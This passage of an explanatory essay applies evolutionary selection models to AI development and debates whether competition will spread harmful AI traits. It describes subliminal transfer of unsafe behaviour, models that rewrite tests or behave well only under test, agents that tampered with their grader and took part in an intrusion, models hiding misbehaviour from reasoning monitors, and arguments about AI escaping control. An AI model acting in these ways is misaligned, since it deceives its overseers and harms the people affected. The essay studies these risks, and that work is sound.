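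This experiment would measure whether the trait keeps customers, but not whether it attracts them. To test that, the developer could randomise the description visitors see before they subscribe and count real purchases. Visitors must have the option of buying nothing, as in the registered survey experiment *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, because otherwise a trait that puts people off AI altogether would look harmless. The default also matters, so a study of safety could randomise whether people have to opt in to an AI product or opt out of it, as Brandimarte, Gutmann and colleagues did with an imaginary AI app in *Privacy Concerns and Willingness to Adopt AI Products*.

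Researchers outside the large companies could run a smaller version with an open model. They would fine-tune two copies to differ in one trait, such as honesty, then offer both on a marketplace at the same price and speed. Demirer and colleagues' regression could then include the trait, because the trait would vary between copies of the same original model. The researchers should count returning customers instead of tokens, in case the more honest copy writes more.

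## When do simple models of selection give the wrong answer?

An experiment can show how strongly customers favour a trait such as honesty, but predicting how common that trait will be in later models requires further assumptions. The breeder's equation assumes that successors inherit a fixed fraction of any difference between their predecessors. Forecasts based on it usually also assume that each individual succeeds or fails independently, that the links between traits and fitness stay the same, that the population is large, and that whoever selects can see the trait. These assumptions are reasonable for a flock of sheep, but AI development can violate all of them, and some of the resulting errors reverse the direction of the predicted change.

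### Successors that all change in the same way

Chance differences between lambs and their parents average out across a flock, but developers change AI models on purpose, so the differences between new models and their predecessors can all be in the same direction.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Each model has labels for details such as its licence, languages and type of task. The researchers treated these labels as genes and compared models fine-tuned from the same parent. On average, these siblings resembled each other more than they resembled the parent.

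Random changes would not make siblings match each other more often than they match their parent. Suppose each child changes a label with probability u, independently of its siblings. It then matches its parent with probability 1 − u. If every change leads to a different new value, two siblings match only when neither has changed, which has the lower probability (1 − u)². But if every change leads to the same new value, siblings also match when both have changed, so the probability is (1 − u)² + u². With u = 0.7, siblings then match 58% of the time, while a parent and child match 30%.

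The changes also had consistent directions. The licence differed in 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs, and 84% of these changes fit a single ordering, broadly from restrictive or commercial licences to permissive ones. For example, Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who shares a modified version to pass on its terms, but when modified versions had a different licence, it was most often one without that condition. Models also tended to lose support for languages other than English, and a child's documentation was about half as long as its parent's.

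In the Price equation, changes between parent models and their descendants belong to the transmission term. Restrictive licences could become rarer in each generation even if models with restrictive and permissive licences had the same number of descendants. A researcher who assumed that descendants always keep their parents' licences would wrongly conclude that developers were avoiding models with restrictive licences.

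The study is weaker evidence about behaviour, because a model's label can change even when the model barely changes. Some of the resemblance between sibling models may also come from software that fills in their pages. About 30% of derived models had documentation containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

A model's behaviour can change without anyone intending it. Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless questions, and in two thirds of cases compliance with harmful requests rose more when they fine-tuned and tested a model in another language than when they did both in English. A developer who tested only in English could therefore pass such a change on without noticing it.

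### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A developer can also train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that students can pick up traits that do not appear in this text, and called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues lists of random numbers. The researchers keep only the outputs that consist entirely of numbers and fine-tune the student on them. In some cases, the student then names cats as its favourite animal much more often than before. This works mainly when the teacher and student start out as the same model.

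The process that can pass on a harmless preference for cats can also weaken safety training. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) suppressed refusal in two teacher models by altering their internal activity. They trained student models on the teachers' answers to up to 1,000 harmless prompts, then gave teachers and students 100 harmful requests.

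| Model and strength of the alteration | Teacher complied | Student complied | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, moderate | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| Llama-2, strong | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Llama-2, strongest | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5, moderate | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5, strong | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5, strongest | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

The last column compares each result with an unaltered teacher and its student, and corresponds to heritability. The breeder's equation treats heritability as a constant, but here it depends on the model and on how far the teacher has changed. A forecast based on the moderately altered Llama-2 would greatly underestimate what the student inherits from a badly compromised teacher. However, the teacher's answers may have been partly related to refusal, because a teacher that cannot refuse may also give fewer warnings when it answers harmless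 questions.

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) tested whether filtering the data prevents this. The researchers trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts, had it carry out 400 safe tasks, and removed every record that mentioned deletion or anything similar. When student models trained on the remaining records were given ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, they chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The rate varied from 9% to 60% between training runs.

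Part of this increase came from the training format, because a control with a harmless teacher also had some effect. That part disappeared when agents could investigate before acting, but the effect of the destructive teacher remained. In that setting, the destructive teacher's students irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of attempts, compared with 6.4% for the original model.

Students may also inherit a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. They compared 30 traits at a time, such as colours or animals, and in 75% of 900 tests some other trait gained more than the teacher's. Random gains would have produced this result in about 97% of tests, so students did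 inherit something specific, though imprecisely. In 56% of tests, a trait from the same group as the teacher's trait gained more than the teacher's trait did.

It is unclear how much this matters for commercial models. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a much smaller set of added ones. The effect was strongest when the added set was medium-sized, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights.

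The transfer also depended on the system prompt. In one experiment, a student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the prompt used in training, but in only 20% when the prompt named ChatGPT instead of Qwen. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the basic method clearly worked in only one of four models and failed to pass on a more complex belief, that AI is superior to humans.

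König, Dang, Zhao and their colleagues all used forms of LoRA, so their results may not apply to full fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Developers should test for this possible route of inheritance, especially when they use LoRA, but it is too unreliable to include in a general forecast.

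### When all copies share one fate

Simple forecasts assume that each individual survives or fails independently, so luck averages out in a large population. But copies of an AI model often succeed or fail together. When OpenAI withdrew HH, for example, it withdrew every copy, including those that had given good advice. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows how a shared fate can change which behaviour spreads.

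In one model of selection, a lineage is a population of copies that follow the same policy. In each round, every copy either completes its task or obeys a rule of conduct that conflicts with the task. The environment then rewards one of these two actions, the same one for every copy. Each copy that took the rewarded action leaves m copies in the next round, and the others leave none.

Suppose 80% of rounds reward the task and 20% reward good conduct. A single copy does best by always choosing the task, which succeeds 80% of the time. But if every copy does this, the lineage dies out in the first round that rewards good conduct.

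If a share f of the copies choose the task, the lineage grows by a factor of mf in a task round and m(1 − f) in a conduct round. These factors multiply from round to round, so long-run growth depends on the average of their logarithms:

growth rate = ln m + 0.8 ln f + 0.2 ln(1 − f)

A lineage's long-run growth rate is highest when 0.8/f = 0.2/(1 − f), where f is the fraction of the time its copies choose the task. This gives f = 0.8, so the fastest-growing lineage takes each action as often as the environment rewards it. Each copy then succeeds 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, compared with 80% for a copy that always chooses the task.

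The table compares three lineages in which each successful copy leaves two copies (m = 2). The last column assumes ten rounds, eight of which reward the task.

| Share choosing the task | Each copy's chance of success | Growth in a task round | Growth in a conduct round | Growth over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | ×1.6 | ×0.4 | ×6.9 |
| 95% | 77% | ×1.9 | ×0.1 | ×1.7 |
| 100% | 80% | ×2 | ×0 | Extinct |

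The cost of the 95/5 split, compared with the best one, is

0.8 ln(0.8/0.95) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05) ≈ 0.14 per round

The lineage therefore shrinks by about 13% relative to the 80/20 lineage in an average round (e^(−0.14) ≈ 0.87), and after ten rounds it is about a quarter as large.

Lineages with more than 80% task-focused copies lose in the long run, but a forecast based on average fitness would predict that lineages with more task-focused copies win. This is because a lineage grows on average by m(0.8f + 0.2(1 − f)) per round, which always increases with f.

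### Can an agent learn when to follow a rule?

A developer rarely knows in advance how often people will reward each action. One approach is to give the task and the rule fixed weights and let the agent compare them. Brennan and colleagues show that if such an agent responds to the value of the task at all, a valuable enough task will almost always make it break the rule, even in situations where people never reward breaking it.

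They calculated the best fixed weights for a simulated environment with 144 situations. The agent's chance of choosing the task was then

P = σ(2.18 × task stakes − 2.98 × conduct stakes)

where the stakes measure how much each action matters, and σ turns any number into a probability. If the conduct stakes are 2.5, the agent breaks the rule 0.5% of the time when the task stakes are 1, but 97% of the time when they are 5. A developer could avoid this by having the agent ignore the task stakes, but it would then choose the task at most half the time, even where humans nearly always want it done.

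Brennan and colleagues' alternative is an agent that learns separately for each kind of situation. If it begins with no preference, its chance of choosing the task is

(1 + rounds that rewarded the task) / (2 + all rounds so far)

With enough experience, this approaches how often humans reward the task. However, later training that rewards only the task can undo what the agent learned. The table covers the case where humans had always rewarded good conduct. The last column applies if an evaluator checks one copy per round.

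| Earlier rounds that rewarded conduct | Task-only rounds until half the copies break the rule | Task-only rounds until a first violation is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

With a hundred times more experience, most copies keep behaving well for a hundred times as long, but the first violation takes only about nine times as long to appear. If the evaluator checks 100 copies per round, the first violation appears roughly ten times sooner. Forgetting makes the problem worse. When an agent moved a tenth of the way towards each new observation, seven or fewer task-only rounds reversed its behaviour, however much good conduct it had learned before.

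Experiments with small neural networks gave similar results. A network that kept training on its whole history broke the rule 12% of the time after about 21 task-only rounds per situation. Comparable networks that trained only on new observations broke it more than 97% of the time after 3.5 rounds. However, networks trained by reinforcement learning moved towards always choosing the action humans rewarded more often, rather than matching the reward frequencies. Always choosing that action is best for a single copy but can wipe out a lineage, so ordinary reinforcement learning may not produce the split between actions that is best for a lineage.

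A developer could instead prohibit an action altogether. Later training could not weaken the prohibition, but the agent could not discover that the prohibition was mistaken. If humans actually reward the task in 5% of cases, a lineage with the prohibition dies out after 20 cases on average.

A strong initial bias towards the rule reduces rule-breaking but can make a group of agents less likely to survive. When humans never reward the task, a strongly biased agent breaks the rule an average of 0.014 times in 139 cases, compared with 4.5 times for an agent with no initial preference. But if humans reward the task 5% of the time, a group of 100 strongly biased copies has a 0.1% chance of surviving those cases, compared with 92% for an unbiased group. Almost none of the biased copies try the task, so usually none survive a round that rewards it.

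### When the 80/20 result fails

The result depends on every copy facing the same judgement. If each user judges only their own copy, luck averages out and the lineage grows fastest when every copy chooses the task. If the judgement is shared in half of the rounds, the lineage grows fastest when 88% of copies choose the task, and if it is shared in only a tenth, when 97% do.

This result also depends on unsuccessful copies leaving no descendants. If copies that break the rule still leave 10% of the usual number, the best share of copies choosing the task rises to 89%, and at 20% or more it is best for every copy to choose the task. If refusing a task is the less harmful mistake, it can instead be best for every copy to obey the rule. This happens, for example, when copies that refuse a rewarded task leave half the usual number of descendants, copies that break the rule leave none, and no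 more than half the rounds reward the task.

Real AI markets have both kinds of judgement. Customers mostly judge their own copies, while a regulator's ban or a developer's release decision affects every copy. A bad round rarely destroys a model, because the developer still has the weights and can retrain it. The 80/20 split is therefore more useful as a warning against forecasting from average success than as a prediction of AI models' behaviour. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that language models behave this way.

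A model can match the rewards in its environment and still behave badly. If finishing a task sometimes meant breaking a rule, an environment that rewarded finishing in 80% of those cases would favour breaking the rule in 80% of them, even if the rule was a good one.

### Correlations that change during selection

Simple forecasts use the initial correlations between traits, but selection can change those correlations. In the earlier example of a model rewarded only for correct answers, two thirds of which were flattering, one update raised flattery from 20% to 30%. At that rate, every answer would be flattering after eight updates. But flattering answers and plain correct ones always grow by the same factor, so flattery stops at 67%, when no wrong answers are left. Correctness then no longer varies, so it can't be correlated with flattery.

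In Soubki and colleagues' experiment, most features inside a language model stopped changing while its accuracy was still improving, perhaps because the remaining right and wrong answers no longer differed much in these features. The researchers note that a feature's correlation with reward may change during training. To forecast a whole run, they would need a further assumption about how quantities like this correlation change from one update to the next.

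Selection can also create a correlation between previously unrelated traits, as in the earlier example of a developer that rejects only models that are neither capable nor safe. Two thirds of the released models are safe, but if customers choose only the capable ones, the safe share falls to half. A forecast based on the original candidates would have predicted that the customers' choice had no effect on safety.

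### Thresholds that stop selecting

A release threshold favours a trait only while some candidates fail. Suppose candidates' safety scores are normally distributed with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 5, and the developer requires a score of at least 75. About 16% pass, with an average score of 77.6, so the threshold raises the average by 7.6 points. Better training then raises the average of the next batch to 85. Nearly all of them pass, and the same threshold adds only 0.3 points.

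The developer now chooses which version to release based on traits other than safety. If capability and safety have a correlation of −0.4, a version one standard deviation more capable than average has an expected safety 2 points below average (0.4 × 5). If successors inherit this loss and the developer keeps choosing in the same way, safety will fall until many candidates fail the threshold again. A forecast based on the first batch would have predicted that safety would keep rising.

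### Goodhart's law

Developers often select for a measure that stands in for what they want, such as a test score for coding ability. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 versions of a coding model. For 990 of them, the test score equals their real ability, and the scores are spread evenly between 60 and 80. The other ten have learned to rewrite the tests, so they score 100 although their real ability is only 40. The average ability of all 1,000 is 69.7. If the developer keeps the 500 versions with the highest scores, average ability rises to about 74. If it keeps only the top ten, average ability falls to 40, because those are the ten that rewrite the tests.

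The breeder's equation predicts that stricter selection produces a larger improvement. This is roughly right as long as high scores come from ability, but the very highest scores may come from something else. If they come from luck, as with the private variants on a leaderboard, the problem is milder, because choosing a high scorer still helps.

Brennan and colleagues mention a real example from 2025, in which Baker and colleagues penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. When the pressure was strong enough, the models kept misbehaving but hid it. Their reasoning then looked better but was less useful for detecting misbehaviour.

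### Chance in small populations

Selection is more predictable when there are many competitors. Biologists often illustrate this with the Moran process, in which one individual at a time is replaced by a copy of another. Suppose a quarter of models start with a trait that makes them 10% more likely to be copied. In a market of 100 models, the trait eventually takes over about 91% of the time. In a market of four, it takes over only 29% of the time, barely more than the 25% for a trait with no advantage.

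A handful of developers make the leading AI models, so events unrelated to a trait can decide whether it spreads. If the developer of the most cautious model loses access to chips, average caution will fall even if customers like caution. When a model succeeds, its other traits spread along with those that helped it. In most runs of Pilgrim and colleagues' token market, all survivors descended from one founding prompt, so anything in that prompt could spread, whether or not it helped.

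Chance can also eliminate a small lineage that follows the 80/20 policy. If five copies choose independently, all five choose the task about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The lineage has a 6.6% chance of dying out each round, including the rare case in which all five choose conduct. An operator could avoid this by assigning four copies to the task and one to conduct.

### Behaviour that tests do not show

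People can select only on the behaviour they observe. Suppose half of a developer's candidate models misbehave in 2% of cases, both in tests and in use. The other half detect tests and never misbehave in them, but do so in 10% of cases in use. If the developer chooses the models with the best test results, the average rate of misbehaviour falls from 1% to zero in tests but rises from 6% to 10% in use.

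A test can also reward the wrong behaviour. In Brennan and colleagues' model, a test environment that rewards only finished tasks favours agents that always choose the task. In their simulated human environment, a lineage of such agents would last an average of 1.6 rounds.

AI agents may be able to influence how people measure them, which sheep bred by a farmer cannot do. Brennan and colleagues describe an OpenAI evaluation from the summer of 2026 in which about 1,200 agents had separate cybersecurity tasks. The agents found a software registry that they could all access and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems.

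Independent investigators found that the agents spent much of their activity on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. They also found refusals, restraint and cases where agents helped others without any benefit to themselves. The incident does not show how the agents acquired this behaviour, but a developer who selected among them by score alone could have favoured those that were best at manipulating the grader.

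### Which failures reverse a forecast?

Weak inheritance makes a change smaller but doesn't reverse it. If successors inherit a quarter of a difference instead of half, the change is half as large. Lucky scores and correlations that fade as variation runs out also mainly affect the size of the change. So does a threshold that most candidates already pass, provided nothing else is pushing the trait the other way.

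Developers can reverse the direction of change that a simple model predicts if they deliberately redesign models to push a trait against selection, and push harder than selection does. Selection for capability can also reverse it once models pass a safety threshold, or when earlier choices have made capability and safety negatively correlated. A shared fate reverses the forecast for lineages that already choose the more frequently rewarded action too often, such as the 95/5 lineage.

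Cheating on a proxy and behaving well only in tests can also reverse the outcome of selection, and stronger selection then makes the problem worse. More tests of the same kind would not reveal this, so a researcher would need to measure the behaviour in real use. Chance does not consistently favour any trait, but in a market with only a few developers, it makes even a correct estimate of selection a poor guide to which traits will spread.

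## Does competition favour harmful traits?

Simple forecasts of selection can be wrong even over a few generations, and some researchers have forecast much further ahead. One group expects competition to spread AI systems that deceive people and resist control, while another expects it to keep AI obedient. Both accept that people and markets select among AI models, but they disagree about how long people will control that selection and whether those people can detect harmful traits and reject them despite competitive pressure.

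### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks made the best-known pessimistic case in 2023. It has six steps:

1. There will be many AI agents, and they will differ.
2. New agents will resemble earlier ones.
3. Some agents will spread more than others.
4. Selfish traits will help agents spread.
5. Competition will prevent people from selecting against those traits.
6. The mechanisms that lead animals to cooperate will not lead AI agents to cooperate with humans.

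The conclusion is that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. The first three steps are Lewontin's conditions. Nobody in this dispute denies that AI can meet them, so the argument depends on the other three steps.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps an agent's own information spread, often at the expense of others. This doesn't require intention, so a system that puts people out of work can count as selfish even if it has no concept of a person.

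The support for the fourth step is mostly examples. Suppose one company tells its agent not to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes make more money. An agent also stays in use longer if switching it off would disrupt its owner's business, or if people have grown attached to it. The protests that brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers fit this pattern, although OpenAI retired the model six months later.

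For the fifth step, Hendrycks points to the history of AI. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Later systems learned for themselves and became far more capable, but their makers did not fully understand how they reached decisions. A developer that insisted on inspectable rules would have lost to those that gave them up. This history shows developers giving up a safety property to gain capability. It is weaker evidence about selfishness, because an opaque program need not be selfish, and the older methods could not have produced anything like a modern chatbot.

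The sixth step concerns cooperation. Animals often help relatives, or others likely to return the favour. Hendrycks argues that AI agents will have more in common with each other than with us, and that agents better than humans at every task would eventually have little to gain from our help. For now, models depend on people for chips, electricity and customers.

Hendrycks expects selection to be strongest if agents change quickly, differ widely and face intense economic or military competition. Generations could pass in minutes if AI systems designed their own successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models that case separately from biological evolution, because such systems would choose their descendants' designs, whereas mutations in DNA are random.

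### Selection as domestication

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but think Hendrycks concludes too much from this. Those conditions cover every kind of selection, including selective breeding by farmers. Evolution's tendency to produce selfish creatures comes from blind selection, which nobody directs. Dog breeding meets the conditions too, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding.

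Biologists usually call animals domesticated if humans control their reproduction. By this standard, today's AI models are domesticated, because people decided which ones to build, release and discard.

Boudry and Friederich stress that domestication does not guarantee safety. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. They object to the idea that a drive for power will emerge by itself, but this doesn't rule out harmful traits that customers or developers choose, such as the flattery in the version of GPT-4o called HH.

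Hendrycks partly anticipated the objection in an appendix, arguing that people mostly select what keeps them competitive. If a company has to build ruthless agents to survive, it hardly matters that humans made the decision. Boudry and Friederich respond with examples of technologies that became safer under competition. Airlines, for example, had good reason to compete on safety. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed the airline's poor security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became much safer, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

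These examples may not carry over to AI. A plane crash is hard to hide, and nuclear regulators know which failures to look for. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has many more uses, and that its makers don't fully understand it. They point out that plant breeders shaped crops for centuries without understanding genes. This shows that people can direct selection without knowing how a trait works. But Boudry and Friederich also note that the breeders' potatoes were sometimes poisonous.

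A model that understood how people select models could hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich think this argument may be circular, because a model needs a selfish motive before it has any reason to hide one. For natural selection to produce that motive, models would have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without developers noticing and responding.

Training could produce a motive much sooner than selection could. As capabilities training continued, checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 increasingly did whatever they predicted the grader would favour, although nobody had selected them for selfishness. Selection would then only have to leave the motive in place, which is easier than creating it. Boudry and Friederich would not call this process Darwinian, but the developer would still have a model with hidden motives.

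They do agree with Hendrycks that blind selection could make AI systems selfish and very dangerous if the systems "went feral", copying themselves and competing for computing power without human supervision.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels argued that AI capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They distinguish "breeder" conditions, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" conditions, in which selection arises in an open environment that nobody controls.

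Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* discusses two examples of selection among computer programs. In Tierra, a digital world, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved, and so did parasites of those parasites. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, AI agents rewrite their own code, which Müller and colleagues see as a step towards ecosystem conditions. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, because humans chose the coding tests that largely decide which agents have descendants.

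Müller and colleagues doubt that breeding will keep AI under control. Farmers have mostly selected animals for traits such as milk yield, which don't affect the farmer's ability to control the animal, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might. AI may not even need great intelligence to escape control, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of the paper. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates its hosts without any intelligence.

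They also warn that imperfect control selects for the ability to escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose one self-copying program in 1,000 can partly evade removal. Each clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary programs but only 90% of the evasive ones, and the survivors then multiply until the population recovers. Evasive programs make up about 1% of the population after one clean-up, 9% after two and half after three. But this kind of selection requires programs that reproduce by themselves, and it can't happen if a developer deletes every copy of a model.

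Boudry does not expect AI systems to develop a desire for power as they become more capable. Chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. This is good evidence that a system can become more skilled without becoming more ambitious, but a chess program can only play chess. A model that can write software and persuade people has skills it could use to escape if it ever had a reason to.

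The two sides also disagree about open models, which anyone can copy and modify. Müller and colleagues argue that selection among these models is more like ecology than farming, because users, platforms and criminals all select for different things. A platform might favour models that hold people's attention, even if the original developer had selected for obedience. Boudry replies that selection by many different people is still breeding, just as thousands of dog owners produced very different dogs without a central plan. If a criminal breeds a model for hacking, Boudry argues, the harm comes from the criminal's intentions.

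Boudry's reply is persuasive against the claim that open models will all come to seek power, but it is less reassuring about harm in general. If most buyers want the same thing, such as low prices, their separate choices will favour the same traits in models, including any harmful ones that come with what buyers want.

### The exchange of July 2026

In July, the journal PNAS, which had published the April paper, printed a shorter version of Boudry's criticism alongside *Reply to Boudry* by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026). They invoked the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. They also argued that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, and that human breeders judge AI only by its outward behaviour and can therefore miss rare but catastrophic failures.

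Testing can miss rare failures. If a model makes no dangerous mistakes in 10,000 independent tests, its true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. At that rate, it would make about 3,000 dangerous mistakes in ten million uses. Dog breeders face the same uncertainty, but AI developers can release a flawed model to millions of users overnight.

Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that precaution can also do harm. For example, several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine because of blood clots, although COVID caused far more of them. Boudry still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The disagreement is mainly about how close current AI is to that danger and how much to give up to prevent it.

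Boudry goes too far in arguing that a model's future spread doesn't depend at all on how well it deceives, and that language models therefore only imitate deceptive people. HH's flattery misled users about the quality of their ideas, and OpenAI released HH partly because users liked its answers. If they liked the answers because of the flattery, misleading people helped the model spread, even if the model had no intentions or desires.

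Boudry also doubts that feral AI would destroy humanity. Computer viruses and antivirus software have been in an arms race for decades without a permanent winner, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Well-behaved AI could also help people hunt down feral AI. The argument seems plausible if feral systems improve no faster than the defences. A system that improved much faster could break the pattern, though Boudry considers such a rapid takeoff very unlikely.

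### An economy in which AI copies itself

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) examine whether market prices could stop harmful AI from spreading. They imagine an economy in which machines run by AI make both consumer goods and new machines. Every machine has to be replaced after each round of production. Each AI has one trait, h, the amount of output it devotes to new machines before it makes anything for people. It copies its own code onto every machine it builds. Firms control only how much electricity a machine gets.

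Suppose an AI machine produces three units of output per round and uses h of them to make new machines. An efficient machine has h = 1, so it replaces itself and makes two units of consumer goods. A faulty one with h = 1.1 makes 1.1 machines and 1.9 units of consumer goods. Whether the fault spreads depends on what buyers can see.

If buyers can see h exactly, the price of faulty machines can fall to zero. A firm with a faulty machine would then lose money by giving it enough electricity to make more than one new machine, so the fault doesn't spread.

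If buyers can't see h at all, faulty and efficient machines sell at the same price and get the same electricity. The faulty line grows by 10% per round, so after 50 rounds it is 117 times its original size, as long as it is still a small part of the economy. In the only stable outcome, machines make only other machines and people have nothing to consume.

In the third case, buyers see a noisy measure of how many machines each machine produced. One might expect a very accurate measure to work almost as well as perfect information, but Ely and Szentes show that even slight noise leads to the same disaster. As a fault gets smaller, its advantage in reproduction shrinks, but the market's ability to penalise it shrinks faster. A simplified formula shows the effect:

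growth factor per round = 1 + ε − kε²

Suppose a fault of size ε brings an advantage of ε and a penalty of kε², where k is larger when buyers' information is more accurate. If k is 100, a fault of 0.02 dies out because its penalty is 0.04, which is larger than its advantage. A fault of 0.001 spreads because its penalty is only 0.0001. Raising k to 10,000 would stop that fault but not one of 0.00001. For any value of k, a small enough fault will spread, and small faults can add up over time.

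The result describes where the economy ends up but not how soon. In the example with k at 100, the fault of 0.001 would take about 770 rounds to double its numbers. Ely and Szentes also assume that people can't change the code, whereas real developers often retrain or replace their models, which would interrupt the copying that the result depends on. Their assumption would be more realistic if AI systems did most of the work of building their successors and people could no longer correct them.

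### Can racing developers afford safety?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies competition between developers rather than between AI systems. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which reduces the risk of a catastrophe. A catastrophe would harm every firm, including any that had dropped out of the race.

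When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms devote a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and the risk of catastrophe is higher. A firm that spends more on safety reduces its own chance of reaching AGI first, while its rivals share the benefit of the lower risk.

When more than a certain number of firms compete, they keep racing even though building AGI has come to have a negative expected value. Suppose winning is worth 100 to a firm, every firm loses 200 in a catastrophe, and AGI has a 40% chance of causing one. The expected value of building AGI alone is then 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm that stays out can expect −80. If joining gives the firm an even chance of winning and doesn't change the risk, it can expect 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 − 80 = −50. Joining is better for the firm, even though both firms would be better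 off if neither raced.

UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* suggests that competitive pressure could explain why some AI leaders call for regulation while spending billions on the technology. Common rules would let them slow down without losing to a rival. A single firm can also help by credibly committing to go slower, because its rivals should then slow down too. Anthropic's postponement of its next training run might have this effect, although rivals may doubt the commitment because the company can end the delay at any time.

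In this model, giving firms more resources always brings AGI closer. When there are few firms, it can also reduce the risk, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. Restricting access to computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with few firms.

The effect of adding competitors depends on the assumptions of the race model. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier model of a dangerous race, finds that two competitors are enough to create the danger, but that adding more makes everyone less reckless. Neither model includes AI traits that spread through selection. Both are still relevant because finding and removing a harmful trait takes time and money that a developer could spend on speed.

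### Markets that made AI worse

Most of the dispute is theoretical, but a few experiments show how competition can change the behaviour of language models. In the most direct experiment, by Pilgrim and colleagues, accuracy rose to 94% in the market that fined agents for mistakes and fell to 10% in the one that charged them for tokens.

The payment rules explain why selection was so strong. In the first market, an agent earned 100 units per answer and paid 500 for each mistake, so it had to be right 80% of the time to break even. At the initial average accuracy of 37%, an agent would have lost 215 units per round and gone bankrupt in the fifth round. In the second market, an agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer, whether or not the answer was right. Answers still averaged 160 tokens in the last round, so agents were still under pressure to write less.

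In the control with random removals, the researchers replaced two agents each round, at least the average turnover in the two markets. Final accuracy was significantly higher than in this control in the market that fined mistakes, and significantly lower in the market that charged for tokens. The loss of accuracy was therefore a side effect of selection for short answers, not drift caused by rewording.

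The experiment used one model and one type of arithmetic problem, with the model's extended reasoning switched off. The agents never communicated or traded with each other. Pilgrim and colleagues had adjusted the rewording instruction, population size and number of rounds in a pilot.

The harm in the token market did not come from agents pursuing their own interests, because they didn't know the market existed. This fits the claim in the title of Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao's 2026 paper, *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*. People who look only for signs of ambition or self-preservation could miss a population of agents that had become useless or careless.

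### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models became more successful, but they also behaved worse, even when their instructions told them to be truthful:

| Setting | Gain in success | Increase in harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
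| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation; 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation; 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

These percentages are relative to the models' original behaviour, so a large increase may start from a low level. They also don't prove that the models won because they deceived people. Training could have made the models more persuasive in other ways, with deception increasing as a side effect. A developer who trained only on sales or engagement would get the deception in either case. Real audiences might react differently from simulated ones, especially if they discovered the lies.

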